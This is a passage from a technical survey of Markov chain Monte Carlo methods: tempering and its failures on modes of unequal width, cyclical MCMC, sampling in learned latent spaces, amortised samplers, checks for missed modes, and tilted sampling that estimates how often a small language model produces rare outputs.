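Each run of annealed importance sampling starts with a draw from an easy, hot distribution and takes a few steps at each colder level, never returning to a hotter one. The run's importance weight is the product of exp[−(βₖ₊₁ − βₖ)E(xₖ)] over the levels, where xₖ is the position just before the change from βₖ to βₖ₊₁. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of the ratio of the cold normalising constant to the hot one, so the method can in principle measure how much probability each mode holds. The warning about uneven weights in ordinary importance sampling applies here too.

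### Modes with the same shape

Tempering has strong guarantees when the modes differ only in position and weight. In *Beyond Log-concavity*, Ge, Lee and Risteski (2017) combined simulated tempering with Langevin dynamics to sample from mixtures of round Gaussians with equal variance. The algorithm can evaluate the density (up to a constant) and its gradient, but is not given the centres. They proved that its running time is polynomial in the dimension, the distance of the centres from the origin, the inverse of the smallest mode's weight and the inverse of the permitted error. The result extends to targets whose density is within a constant factor of such a mixture, though the running time grows with that factor.

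Zhou extends the guarantee to other single-peaked shapes, provided all the modes have the same shape and its logarithm curves downwards everywhere by an amount within fixed limits. With random-walk proposals, his bound on the number of steps grows as d² and as (log D)², whereas an ordinary chain's time grows exponentially in D².

Small modes still require a lot of computation. Zhou's bound contains the inverse square of the smallest mode's weight, so a smallest mode with 1% of the probability contributes a factor of 10,000. The bound is an upper limit, and real runs may be much faster.

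These guarantees rest on four conditions, which *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering* (Woodard, Schmidler and Huber, 2009) summarises from a companion paper. The chain must mix quickly inside each mode, it must mix quickly between modes at the hottest level, neighbouring levels must overlap, and no mode may lose too much of its probability as the target flattens. Modes of the same shape meet the last condition. If two such modes are well separated and have weights w₁ and w₂, the ratio of their masses at inverse temperature β is (w₁/w₂)^β, which moves towards 1 as β falls.

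### Modes with different widths

Take two well-separated Gaussians in d dimensions, each with half the probability, one with standard deviation 1 and the other with standard deviation 2. The wide mode covers 2ᵈ times the volume of the narrow one, and its peak is 2ᵈ times lower, so the two masses are equal. Raising the density to the power β reduces the difference in height to 2^(dβ) and leaves the ratio of volumes at 2ᵈ. At inverse temperature β,

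mass of wide mode / mass of narrow mode = 2^(d(1−β)).

In 100 dimensions and at β = 0.5, the wide mode has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times the mass of the narrow one. Even at β = 0.9, the ratio is 2¹⁰, about 1,000. A hot copy therefore has almost no chance of being in the narrow mode, so it almost never passes a location there to colder copies. Movement in the other direction is also blocked. A copy that starts in the narrow mode has much lower energy than copies in the wide one, so the swap rule keeps it near the cold end of the ladder.

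Woodard and colleagues define the persistence of a region as its probability at inverse temperature β divided by its probability at β = 1, capped at 1. In this example, the narrow mode's persistence at β = 0.5 is about 2⁻⁴⁹. They prove that if a region has low persistence over a range of temperatures, and local moves rarely leave it at the colder levels, then both parallel and simulated tempering are exponentially slow. The result holds for any number and choice of temperatures, so adding levels does not help. Ge and colleagues also give an example in which simulated tempering takes exponential time on two Gaussians whose covariances differ only by a constant factor.

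The usual checks can give good results while this happens. If every copy starts in the wide mode, swaps between neighbours succeed at the intended rate and the hottest chain moves freely over the regions it reaches. Woodard and colleagues stress that practitioners commonly take these two signs as evidence of good mixing. Annealed importance sampling has the same weakness. Thousands of runs would almost certainly all end in the wide mode with fairly even weights, and the estimated normalising constant would be about half the true value.

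Łatuszyński and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem. Their target has two equally weighted Gaussians, one with twice the other's variance (about 1.4 times the width), in 2 to 64 dimensions. An ordinary random walk sampled only one mode in four or more dimensions. Adaptive parallel tempering, with five levels and 150,000 iterations, estimated the mean well in up to 32 dimensions but much less well in 64. By the same calculation as above, the wide mode outweighs the narrow one at β = 0.5 by a factor of 256 in 32 dimensions and about 65,000 in 64. The loss of the narrow mode may therefore explain the failure, but the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of using only five levels.

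Tempering was also the slowest of the four methods tested. Its 64-dimensional run took 205 minutes, compared with 6 for the random walk. A sampler that first searches for the modes and then proposes jumps fitted to each one took 26 minutes and had almost no error.

### Abrupt changes with temperature

Tempering also relies on the target changing gradually along the ladder. Bhatnagar and Randall study the three-state mean-field Potts model, in which each of n sites takes one of three colours and each pair of sites with the same colour raises a configuration's probability. The distribution has three modes at low temperature, each dominated by one colour, but only a single disordered mode at high temperature, with roughly equal numbers of each colour.

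In the two-colour (Ising) case, one mode gradually divides into two as the temperature falls, but with three colours the change is abrupt. Near the critical temperature, the ordered and disordered modes are both likely, and the states between them are exponentially unlikely. Spacing the temperatures more closely doesn't help the sampler move between the modes, because these in-between states are improbable at every temperature. Bhatnagar and Randall prove that simulated tempering is exponentially slow here for any schedule, and Woodard and colleagues also attribute this result to low persistence.

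Tempering can even make sampling slower. Bhatnagar and Randall show that in certain cases the tempered chain takes exponentially longer to mix than an ordinary Metropolis chain run only at the temperature of interest. The conventional view was that a ladder of temperatures that didn't help would add work only in proportion to some power of its length.

### Changing the path

Raising the density to a power is only one way to build intermediate distributions. For the Potts model, Bhatnagar and Randall design others that also offset the huge number of disordered states, and tempering with these distributions mixes in polynomial time. The design uses detailed knowledge of the model, and they acknowledge that one can sample these particular systems without a Markov chain.

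*Weight-Preserving Simulated Tempering* (2018) takes a more general approach and modifies the flattened targets so that each mode keeps its share of the probability. In the 100-dimensional example, this would multiply the density around the narrow mode by about 2⁵⁰ at β = 0.5, relative to the density around the wide one. The paper also explains that some earlier results showed the required computation growing only linearly with dimension because they assumed that the chain at each temperature mixes instantly.

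Łatuszyński and colleagues' Annealed Leap-Point Sampler combines this correction with colder levels, where β is above 1. Modes are sharper at these levels and look more like bell curves, so jumps aimed from one mode to another succeed more often. A separate hot chain searches for modes and climbs the gradient to reach their peaks. The sampler can properly weight the modes that this search finds, but not any that it misses.

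### Tempering in learned models

An early use of parallel tempering with learned models, around 2010, was in training restricted Boltzmann machines, which are networks of on-off units that assign an energy to each joint pattern of visible and hidden units. Each training step compares averages over the data with averages over the model's own distribution, and the model averages require a Markov chain. As training strengthens the connections, the barriers between patterns rise and the chain gets stuck. If a ladder scales all the energies down to zero, every unit at its hot end is an independent coin flip.

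The energy of a neural network's weights is the total loss over the training set plus a term for the prior. An exact swap therefore needs a pass over the whole training set, as an exact accept-reject step does. Replica-exchange SGLD instead runs SGLD at two or more temperatures and estimates the energy difference from a batch of data.

The noise in that estimate biases the swaps. Let Δβ = βᵢ − βⱼ, and suppose the estimate of Eᵢ − Eⱼ has normally distributed noise with variance s². The noise raises the average of exp[Δβ(Eᵢ − Eⱼ)] by a factor of exp(Δβ²s²/2), because overestimating the exponent raises the exponential more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Replica-exchange SGLD corrects for this by subtracting Δβ²s²/2 from the exponent before deciding on the swap.

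In the earlier example, with Δβ = 0.2 and energies of 10 and 14, the sampler should accept the swap 0.45 times as often as the reverse swap. With noise of standard deviation 5 and no correction, it accepts the swap with an average probability of 0.52 and the reverse with 0.92, a ratio of 0.57. Over many swaps, the cold copy would be in high-energy states too often. With the correction, the probabilities are 0.37 and 0.83, which brings the ratio back to 0.45. The correction is exact for swaps if the noise is normal and its variance is known, but it does not remove the errors that SGLD makes between swaps.

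With large datasets, the correction can make accepted swaps very rare. Suppose there are a million training examples, the batch has 1,000, and the gap between the two networks' losses varies across examples with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise in the estimated energy difference has a standard deviation of about 3,200. Even if it were only 50, with Δβ = 0.2 the corrected rule would accept a swap between copies of equal energy about once in 1.7 million attempts. To make swaps more frequent, a researcher can use much larger batches, space the temperatures far more closely, or weaken the correction and tolerate the resulting bias.

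The ladder itself also takes a lot of memory or computation. For a network with 100 million weights, about the largest that Hitchcock and Hoogland used to test their samplers, the ratio 1 + 1/√d is 1.0001. Going from β = 1 to β = 0.01 would take about 46,000 levels. Storing a copy of the weights at each level, at four bytes per weight, would take about 18 terabytes. Simulated tempering would store only one copy, but a random walk along the ladder would need around two billion level moves to cross it. These figures assume that every weight affects the loss about as strongly as a coordinate of a Gaussian affects its energy. Many weights in a real network affect the loss much less, so a shorter ladder may be enough, but we can't calculate its length from the number of weights alone.

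### Cyclical MCMC

Cyclical MCMC avoids the extra copies and the swaps. A single chain heats up and cools down on a fixed schedule, and the researcher keeps the draws from the cold end of each cycle. The hot phase is meant to find a new mode and the cold phase to sample it. Zhang and colleagues proposed the method in 2019 for the weights of neural networks, mostly with SGLD and a related sampler that adds momentum. It needs little more computation than ordinary SGLD, but no accept-reject step controls the temperature changes.

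Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On cyclical MCMC sampling*, prove that cyclical MCMC converges to the target if the chain mixes fast at every temperature and the cycles are long enough. A second theorem describes a different limit when mixing is slow. If the chain stops moving between modes at some point in the cooling phase but still has time to mix within one, the final draws have nearly the right shape within each mode, but each mode's weight is the probability that the chain was in it at that point.

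The test uses two equally weighted bell curves centred at 5 and −5, with 1,000 cycles of 5,000 steps. When both have standard deviation 1, the method gives the mode at 5 a weight of 0.497, almost exactly the correct 0.5. When the mode at −5 has standard deviation 0.1 instead, the estimate for the mode at 5 rises to 0.87, although the correct weight is still 0.5. By the one-dimensional version of the earlier formula, a mode ten times as wide as the other holds 87% of the mass at β ≈ 0.17, so one would expect this result if the chain stopped switching between modes at about that temperature.

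A two-dimensional test with 25 modes gave the same pattern. It ran for a billion steps, in 50,000 cycles of 20,000. The estimated weights were accurate when the modes had equal variances but poor when the variances differed. The estimated shape of the narrowest mode was good in both cases.

Parallel tempering also handles unequal widths badly, but its accept-reject steps make it converge to the correct distribution, so a long enough run would fix the weights. With cyclical MCMC, more cycles of the same length only give a more precise estimate of the wrong weights. Longer cycles can help, but Wang and colleagues expect they would have to be exponentially long when the widths differ.

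The bias favours flat, wide modes. Wang and colleagues call for more research but suggest this could be useful for prediction, because it overstates uncertainty and flatter solutions seem to generalise better in deep learning. It is a drawback when estimating what share of the networks that fit the data behave in a certain way. If a behaviour occurs only in narrow modes, cyclical MCMC may find examples of it and still greatly underestimate how common it is. The theorems also assume that the chain leaves the correct distribution unchanged at each temperature. SGLD does not do this exactly, and Wang and colleagues do not include SGLD in their analysis.

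## Does sampling in a deeper representation help?

A sampler can run its Markov chain in a space where small steps correspond to large changes in the original data. A neural network turns an image into successive layers of numbers, called representations. Early layers follow the pixels closely, while deeper ones tend to record more abstract properties, such as which object the image contains. Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues conjectured in *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (2012) that Markov chains mix faster in the deeper layers.

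Their example is a picture and its negative. In pixel space these are two separate modes, because a chain would have to change nearly every pixel to get from one to the other, and the images in between are very improbable. If a deep representation has one bit that inverts black and white, the chain can get from one to the other in a single small step by flipping that bit, which leaves the picture about as probable as before.

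### The 2012 conjecture and its tests

Bengio and colleagues attribute the faster mixing to disentangling. A good deep representation uses different units for different factors of variation, such as the object, its pose and the lighting, so a chain can change one factor without changing the others. They expect disentangling to unfold the curved regions where real images lie, so that a straight line between two images passes through other plausible images. They also expect plausible images to fill more of the space, so that a random step is less likely to produce an implausible one.

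The experiments used MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits, and the Toronto Face Database. One model was a deep belief network, a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, each trained on the hidden-unit patterns of the one below. Its chain runs in the top machine by Gibbs sampling, which alternately redraws the hidden units given the visible ones and the visible units given the hidden ones. The network then converts each sample to pixels. The other model was a contractive autoencoder, which encodes and reconstructs images with a penalty that makes the code insensitive to small changes in the image. Its chain alternates between reconstructing an image and adding noise in the directions that the code captures.

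On MNIST, a first-layer chain kept producing the same digit while a second-layer chain moved between digits. On the faces, Bengio and colleagues found that deeper chains visited more classes in runs of 10, 20 and 100 samples. Blending two dissimilar faces halfway in pixel space could produce two overlapping mouths, but blending them in the second layer produced a single mouth.

They also scored 10,000 samples from each model by the log-likelihood that the samples imply for held-out test images. Higher is better:

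| Model and data | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 67.7 | 121.2 |
| Belief network, MNIST | −243.9 | 137.9 |
| Autoencoder, faces | 591.9 | 2,110.1 |
| Belief network, faces | 604 | 1,908.8 |

The deeper layer made classes easier to tell apart, even if classes are also easier to move between there. Adding the belief network's second layer to the inputs of a linear classifier reduced its error on MNIST from 1.62% to 1.33%, which fits the idea that deeper layers separate the factors.

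### How much the tests show

The experiments change the target distribution as well as the sampler. A belief network with one layer is a restricted Boltzmann machine, and adding a second layer gives a different distribution over images. The second-layer chain may move faster partly because its target puts more probability between the modes. Bengio and colleagues point out that a poorly trained model mixes easily for the same reason. The sampled networks also had only two layers, so the results provide little evidence about deeper networks.

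Counting the classes a chain visits shows that it moves between them, but not that it spends the right amount of time in each. For example, a run of 1,000 samples with 91% of its time on one digit and 1% on each of the other nine would almost certainly visit all ten.

The log-likelihoods are harder to interpret. They come from a Parzen window estimate, which places a small bell curve on every generated sample, averages the curves into a density, and evaluates that density at the test images. *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models* (2013) warns that such a score depends on the sampling procedure as well as the model, and tends to be too low when the chain mixes badly. If most of the 10,000 samples show one digit, test images of the other digits get a very low density. The −243.9 could therefore be due to poor mixing, a bad model, or both.

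A high score is no more reliable. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) lists MNIST scores of 121 for a stacked contractive autoencoder and 138 for a deep belief network, which match the second-layer results above. Real training images score 243, but a crude model that outputs copies of 10,000 cluster averages scores 313, even though its true log-likelihood is minus infinity. Theis and colleagues advise against Parzen estimates in general. Annealed importance sampling is better where feasible, and *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) cites a finding that it is about 100 times more accurate.

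The 2012 results are good evidence that deeper chains reach more kinds of image, since this is visible in the samples, but they are weak evidence about the proportions of each kind.

### Keeping the target fixed

A fairer test uses the deeper layers only to propose moves for a chain whose target distribution stays the same. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) suggested that upper layers could help lower ones in this way, much as hot copies help cold ones in parallel tempering. Desjardins, Luo and colleagues built such a sampler for restricted Boltzmann machines in *Deep Tempering* (2014).

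The lower machine's hidden layer and the upper machine's visible layer have the same number of units, so the two can exchange patterns. Let h be the lower machine's current hidden pattern and v the upper machine's current visible pattern. The sampler accepts the exchange with probability

min(1, [P_low(v) P_up(h)] / [P_low(h) P_up(v)]).

P_low is the lower machine's distribution over its hidden patterns, and P_up is the upper machine's distribution over its visible patterns. Both normalising constants cancel. The accept-reject step leaves the lower machine's distribution unchanged, however poor the upper machine is.

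Desjardins and colleagues used the method while training machines with 10 hidden units on images made from five noise patterns. With so few units, they could compute the likelihood exactly instead of relying on Parzen estimates. The best single machine reached a log-likelihood of −329.6, and one trained with a second machine above it reached −120.4. Earlier work with about 50 tempered chains had reached about −175. A different tempering scheme did slightly better than the two-machine stack, at −110.5, but used 505 chains compared with the stack's 10.

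However, the upper machine learns from the training data as encoded by the lower machine, not from the lower machine's own distribution. Desjardins and colleagues therefore expect its long jumps to favour modes that the data support. A spurious mode, which the lower machine has learned without such support, may have no counterpart in the upper machine. The chain would weight that mode correctly in the long run but might have to reach it by short steps. This matters when the aim is to describe the model's behaviour and not just its training data.

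In *Accelerated Sampling with Stacked Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz, Roussel and colleagues (2024) trained a stack of these machines one at a time, making each layer smaller than the last. On images of the digits 0 and 1, a stack of four machines switched often between the digits, while ordinary Gibbs sampling stayed on a single digit. On artificial protein sequences, the stack switched between the two families, while Gibbs sampling and parallel tempering almost never did. The tempering runs used up to 1,000 temperatures, spaced evenly in β, and better-tuned spacing might have improved their results.

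They also calculated the mixing time for very wide machines trained on two data points. For a stack of two, it depends on how long the upper machine takes to cross between modes or how long it takes for an exchange to be accepted, whichever is longer. Compressing the representation more strongly lowers the upper machine's barrier but makes exchanges rarer, so an intermediate amount of compression works best. Even then, the mixing time grows exponentially with the number of visible units N, though with a smaller exponent. If the stack reduced the time from exp(0.02N) to exp(0.01N) steps, for example, it would need 22,000 steps instead of 485 million at N = 1,000, but still about 10¹³ at N = 3,000.

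Slow mixing remains a problem for restricted Boltzmann machines despite better samplers. Bereux, Decelle and colleagues (2025), in *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, describe it as an obstacle to training, especially on highly structured data.

### What a chain in latent space samples

Most later work runs the chain in the latent space of a decoder, a network f that turns a latent vector z into an output x = f(z). Let p(z) be a simple distribution over latent vectors, such as a standard normal, and let p_f(x) be the distribution of outputs it produces. Now run a chain on z with a target proportional to p(z) r(f(z)), where r is any non-negative score for outputs. For any quantity g(x), the chain's long-run average is

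E over p(z) of [g(f(z)) r(f(z))] / E over p(z) of [r(f(z))].

Drawing z and applying f is the same as drawing x from p_f, so this equals

E over p_f of [g(x) r(x)] / E over p_f of [r(x)].

The outputs therefore follow the decoder's distribution multiplied by r and renormalised. Venkatraman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Outsourced Diffusion Sampling*. They note that f need not be smooth or invertible, and that the sampler never has to compute p_f.

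Sampling some other target π(x) is harder, because the score r(x) must then be proportional to π(x)/p_f(x), and computing it requires p_f. p_f must also be positive wherever π is. For example, if a decoder never generates a seven, no chain in its latent space will produce one, however well the chain mixes.

A normalising flow meets the first requirement. It is an invertible network whose input and output have the same dimension, and its density is p_f(x) = p(z)/|det J(z)|, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f and the determinant measures how much f stretches volume near z. Substituting this into the score gives the correct latent target:

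π(f(z)) · |det J(z)|.

Without the determinant, the chain samples regions in the wrong proportions. If f stretches one region ten times as much as another, the chain under-represents the more stretched region by a factor of ten relative to the other.

### Learned transport maps

A transport map is a function that carries one distribution onto another, and a flow can learn one from a bell curve to a target with several modes. With an ideal map, the two-Gaussian target with a = 6 becomes a single standard normal curve in latent space, and a chain explores that curve easily. Moving z from −0.1 to 0.1 moves x from about −4.6 to 4.6, across the valley that stops an ordinary chain. To do this, the map needs a slope of about 66 million at z = 0.

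A real map is only approximate, and it helps the chain cross to modes that the flow already represents reasonably well. Suppose the flow gives the left-hand mode 0.1% of the probability when the correct share is half. That mode then occupies the part of latent space below z = −3.1, and the chain must reach it through points with about 0.8% of the density at z = 0, which is a mild barrier. If the flow gives the mode only one billionth of the probability, the boundary moves to z = −6.0, where the density is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ of its value at z = 0, much the same as in the original valley. The correct latent target still gives each mode half the probability, but a chain that starts on the right will probably never reach the left.

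Venkatraman and colleagues find that latent targets are often smoother than the corresponding targets in data space. In one example, well-separated modes in data space merge into a much smoother distribution in latent space. But they add that latent targets can still have several modes, and that MCMC has mixed slowly in the latent spaces of flows and other generators.

### Steering an image generator

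Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, looked for varied images that activate a chosen unit in an image classifier. Their chain moves through a list of 4,096 features h taken from a deep layer of a classifier, and a generator G turns each list into an image. A step has the form

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + ε₁ (R(hₜ) − hₜ) + ε₂ ∇log C(G(hₜ)) + noise of size ε₃.

R is a network trained to remove noise from features, so the first correction moves h towards typical values. C is the classifier's output for the chosen class.

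The version that sampled pixels directly mixed slowly, and the versions that sampled in feature space mixed faster. An earlier method without the learned prior often produced nearly the same image from different random starting points.

The best images came from ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and a noise size of ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷. A Langevin step that multiplies the gradient by 1 should have noise of size √2. Noise of 10⁻¹⁷ is so small that adding it to a number near 1 changes nothing in standard computer arithmetic. The procedure also has no accept-reject step. It is in effect an optimiser with a learned bias towards realistic features, so how often an image type appears among its results does not estimate that type's probability.

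Sampling in a deeper representation can still find examples. For a hidden unit that earlier researchers had labelled a face detector, it produced human faces, dog faces and objects that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house. A researcher who looked only at the unit's strongest responses might have missed the house windows.

When Nguyen and colleagues guided the generator with a captioning network, it failed on some subjects missing from its training categories, including people and giraffes. It did produce alleys and hotel rooms, which were also missing from those categories, so one cannot tell exactly what a generator can produce from a list of its training categories.

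### Short runs, including for text

Latent energy-based models learn a more flexible distribution over the latent vector z. *Learning Latent Energy-Based Models via Interacting Particle Langevin Dynamics* (2025) defines this distribution as proportional to exp(−U(z)), where U can be a neural network, and uses a decoder to turn z into data. Since z is continuous even when the data are words, Langevin dynamics can follow gradients that token sequences don't have. *PPSEBM* (2025) uses this design for text, with a decoder that generates one token at a time.

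Samplers for energy-based models usually take a small, fixed number of Langevin steps from a simple starting distribution. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) applies this method to compressed images and tunes the noise separately from the step size. It calls the resulting sampler "efficient but biased". The distribution of the final states depends on the starting distribution, the step size and the number of steps, as well as on the energy. Such a sampler can therefore make good images without producing them in the proportions the energy model assigns.

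Recent language models use similar steps to refine their internal states. *Think Consistently, Reason Efficiently* (2025) applies Langevin updates to latent "thoughts", vectors that replace written reasoning, starting from the output of an assistant model. The chain converges to its stated target distribution only with small steps, enough time and suitable regularity conditions. *OpenEBFM* (2026) calls its latent updates MCMC but omits the noise because training was more stable without it, so the updates are gradient descent towards a low-energy state. Such a state may lead to better text, but how often the updates reach each state depends on its basin of attraction rather than the energy model's probabilities.

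### Replacing the chain with a trained generator

Amortised sampling trains a second network to draw from the target directly. The heavy computation happens during training, after which each new sample takes little compute and is independent of the last. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are a common kind of amortised sampler. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) describes them as policies that build objects piece by piece, producing each object with probability proportional to its reward. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026) lists fine-tuning large language models as one use.

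For text the idea is fairly simple. Let the reward R(x) be the unnormalised tilted distribution, p(x) exp(λ s(x)), and let q(x) be the probability that the trained generator writes x. Training adjusts q and a single number Z to reduce

[log Z + log q(x) − log R(x)]²

on many texts x. If this loss is zero for every possible text, then q(x) = R(x)/Z, which is exactly the tilted distribution. The network has then learned to account for all the possible continuations that make token-by-token sampling from this distribution so hard.

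When a generator trains on its own output, the loss is computed only on texts it generates. Suppose the target has two modes, each with a total reward of 1, so the correct Z is 2. A generator that writes only texts from the first mode, in the right proportions and with Z = 1, has zero loss on all of them. Its loss on texts from the second mode would be enormous, but it never generates any. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) describes the same failure, in which the loss looks converged although the model is badly wrong about undiscovered modes. If reaching a mode takes five choices that each have probability 1%, a generator needs about ten billion attempts on average to find it. Training several generators from different random starts may not help, because they can settle on the same modes.

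Better exploration can make a large difference. Malek, Sharma and Lahlou (2025), in *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, added a second GFlowNet that searches for cases where the first has a high loss. On one sequence-generation task, it found over 40 times as many distinct valid modes as the methods they compared it with. But the second GFlowNet still has to reach a region before a high loss there can lead it to sample that region more.

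A sampler that finds a distribution's modes may still get their relative weights wrong. *Fixed-point neural samplers on discrete spaces* (2026) tests the weights separately on the Potts model, whose modes, unlike those of most learned models, are known in advance. Its sampler kept the error in these weights low across a grid of temperatures and external fields.

### Lost modes and wrong weights

Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, separates two ways in which a trained sampler can go wrong. Let pⱼ be the target's share of probability in mode j and qⱼ the sampler's share. The probability that the sampler under-represents is

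M = Σ max(pⱼ − qⱼ, 0).

Part of M comes from modes that the sampler never enters (qⱼ = 0), and the rest comes from modes it enters too rarely. Each standard check detects only one of these parts.

If a distribution has two equal modes and a sampler reproduces the first perfectly but never enters the second, the sampler's effective sample size is perfect but its estimate of the normalising constant is half the true value. Annealed importance sampling also underestimates the constant when it misses a mode. Comparing the estimate with a reliable one from outside the sampler shows that part of the distribution is missing.

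If the sampler enters both modes but splits its draws 90% to 10%, the effective sample size falls to 36% of the number of draws, which is a clear warning. The estimated normalising constant is still correct on average, so comparing constants does not reveal the uneven split.

In a 16-dimensional test with eight modes, Xu found that trained samplers had effective sample sizes of 91% to 97% even though they missed 78% to 87% of the target's probability. He proposes searching for modes from many starting points, estimating each mode's probability mass from its height and curvature, and comparing those masses with where the sampler's draws fall. On artificial targets with known answers, this method estimated the missing probability to within 0.001, using 2.7% as much computation as training.

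A further check tests whether extra starting points still turn up new modes. Of 60 test cases, 16 passed, and 15 of those were accurate to within 0.01. But Xu also proves that no finite number of evaluations, read at finite precision, can rule out a large unseen mode. His search, like any from random starting points, can miss modes with small basins of attraction, and so can the check. The method also needs second derivatives of the energy, so in its current form it can examine a sampler in a continuous latent space but not one that works directly on tokens.

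## Can sampling reveal the rare and varied outputs of a language model?

The Metropolis-Hastings chain for text described earlier can explore a language model's outputs by repeatedly rewriting their endings. At each step, it cuts the current text at a random token and proposes a replacement for what follows. Tokens are discrete, so the chain has no gradient to follow, but the model can supply new endings that fit the preceding text. Physicists developed this method, called transition path sampling, to study the trajectories of physical systems.

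### Cut, regenerate, accept or reject

Write the current text as x = ua, where u is the part before the cut and a is the old ending. The proposal is y = ub, with a new ending b. If all texts have the same length, each cut is as likely from y as from x, so the choice of cut drops out of the calculation. The chain proposes b with probability p(b | u), and from y it would propose a with probability p(a | u). For the tilted target p(x) exp(λ s(x)), the Metropolis-Hastings ratio is

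r = [p(u) p(b | u) exp(λ s(y)) · p(a | u)] / [p(u) p(a | u) exp(λ s(x)) · p(b | u)] = exp(λ[s(y) − s(x)]).

The model's probabilities all cancel, which gives the rule stated in the first section. A researcher therefore needs only completions and their scores, and could run the chain on a commercial model without seeing its weights, provided its interface can continue a partly written answer. If the completions vary in length, the ratio is multiplied by (length of x)/(length of y).

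Dorman and colleagues give an example using the automated readability index, which is 4.71 times the number of letters per word, plus half the number of words per sentence, minus 21.43. The sentence "The sky is blue, radiant and dazzling" has 30 letters in 7 words and scores 2.26. Changing the last word to "cloudy" removes two letters and lowers the score to 0.91. With λ = 0.1, the chain accepts this change with probability exp(−0.135), or 0.87.

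Another common target is the power distribution, which is proportional to p(x)^α for some α above 1. It favours text to which the model already gives a high probability. Here the model's probabilities cancel only in part:

r = [p(b | u)^α · p(a | u)] / [p(a | u)^α · p(b | u)] = [p(b | u) / p(a | u)]^(α−1).

With α = 4, the chain always accepts a more probable ending. It accepts an ending half as probable as the old one with probability (1/2)³, or one time in eight.

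### Rare outputs of a small model

Dorman and colleagues ran the tilted chain on TinyStories-8M, a small model Eldan and Li trained on children's stories. They used one main prompt, 100-token completions and two scores: the readability index, capped at 15, and the log-probability the model gives the whole completion. For each score, they tilted towards high values at ten strengths and towards low values at ten strengths, and each of ten chains ran for 40,000 steps at each strength. A chain starts with the weakest tilt and moves on to stronger ones, so each stage begins near the completions it needs to sample.

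Each step regenerates half of the completion on average, so the 8 million steps for each score took about 400 million tokens. The 4.2 million completions drawn directly for comparison took about the same number.

To turn the tilted draws into probabilities under the original model, they used the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), an estimator from computational chemistry. MBAR treats all the draws, including 200,000 direct ones, as a single sample from a mixture of the tilted distributions. If Nₖ of the N draws come from tilt λₖ, the importance weight of a draw x is

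w(x) = 1 / Σₖ (Nₖ/N) exp(λₖ s(x)) / Z(λₖ).

Nobody knows the normalising constants Z, but each one is an average under the original model, so the same weights can estimate it:

Z(λⱼ) = average over all N draws of w(x) exp(λⱼ s(x)).

Solving these equations together, with Z(0) fixed at 1, gives all the constants and therefore all the weights. The estimated probability of an event is then the average of w(x) over all the draws, counting zero for draws where the event doesn't happen.

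Suppose one completion in 1,000 scores 1 and the rest score 0, and a tilt multiplies the probability of each 1 by 1,000. The normalising constant Z is then about 2, and about half the tilted draws score 1. With 1,000 direct draws and 1,000 independent tilted ones, each draw that scores 1 has a weight of 1/(0.5 + 0.5 × 1,000/2), or about 0.004. About a quarter of all the draws score 1, so the estimate is 0.25 × 0.004 = 0.001, which is correct. This estimate uses about 500 completions that score 1, while the direct draws alone would contain about one.

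The direct sample is too small to capture outputs much rarer than one in 4.2 million (about 2 × 10⁻⁷), and its readability scores stay within the range of the training data. The MBAR estimates extend well beyond that range, to probabilities of about 10⁻¹⁴. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁶ tokens to produce one completion that rare, roughly ten months of the traffic that Google reported for its Gemini models in 2025. Dorman and colleagues describe the improvement in their conference slides as a factor of 10⁸, based on a count of about a million samples. They give the count as about seven million in their paper, and with equal numbers of tokens the improvement is closer to 2 × 10⁷.

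Among the rare completions in the samples, many of the hardest to read were highly repetitive, including one about a character called Trurururu in which the syllable "ru" repeats more than fifty times. A single very long word can easily raise the index. In a passage of 50 four-letter words, replacing one with a 104-letter word adds over 9 points. Surprisingly, the model gave some of these completions a high probability, although nothing like them appears in its training stories. Dorman and colleagues suggest that outside the range of its training data the model falls back on simple patterns such as repetition. They also point out that repeated tokens are easy to count while the model is generating text, so a filter that needs little compute could catch many such outputs early.

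### How far to trust the tail

The examples are certain because anyone can compute their scores and probabilities, but the estimated frequencies are much less certain. Dorman and colleagues discarded all draws at any tilt where their convergence statistic was 1.1 or more. Their formula omits the square root in R-hat, so this threshold corresponds to an R-hat of about 1.05, which is still looser than the 1.01 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend. R-hat also can't detect a kind of completion that all ten chains missed.

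When Dorman and colleagues compared estimates from the first half of each run with estimates from the whole run, some in the tail had changed by nearly as much as their final value. The changes were often about half the width of the confidence intervals. These intervals come from resampling whole chains, so they cannot show an error that all the chains share. Dorman and colleagues conclude that the tail estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude, but they recommend longer runs because more chains would narrow the intervals without removing this error.

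Strongly tilted chains often got stuck on a single repetitive completion. To escape, a chain has to change the early tokens, but only one cut in ten falls in the first tenth of the text. Such a cut also discards nearly all the text that made the score extreme, so the chain usually rejects the new version. Dorman and colleagues suggest parallel tempering, in which chains at different tilts exchange completions, but they didn't test it. Direct sampling provides independent draws at λ = 0, so the easiest level always mixes perfectly, which isn't true for most targets.

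The score must also vary gradually. Suppose it is 1 for an unsafe completion and 0 for a safe one. Until the chain finds an unsafe completion, every proposal has the same score, so r is always 1 and the chain accepts everything. It therefore finds unsafe text no faster than ordinary sampling from the model would. Dorman and colleagues recommend tilting by a smoother quantity that tends to rise with the one of interest, such as a count of suspicious words. This tilt doesn't help to find unsafe completions that contain none of those words.

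They repeated the analysis with four other prompts. The tilted chains reached further into the tails than direct sampling in nearly every case, but did worse in one tail for one prompt, where the tilts probably needed adjusting. Nobody has yet checked the estimates furthest into the tails against a known answer.

### Power sampling

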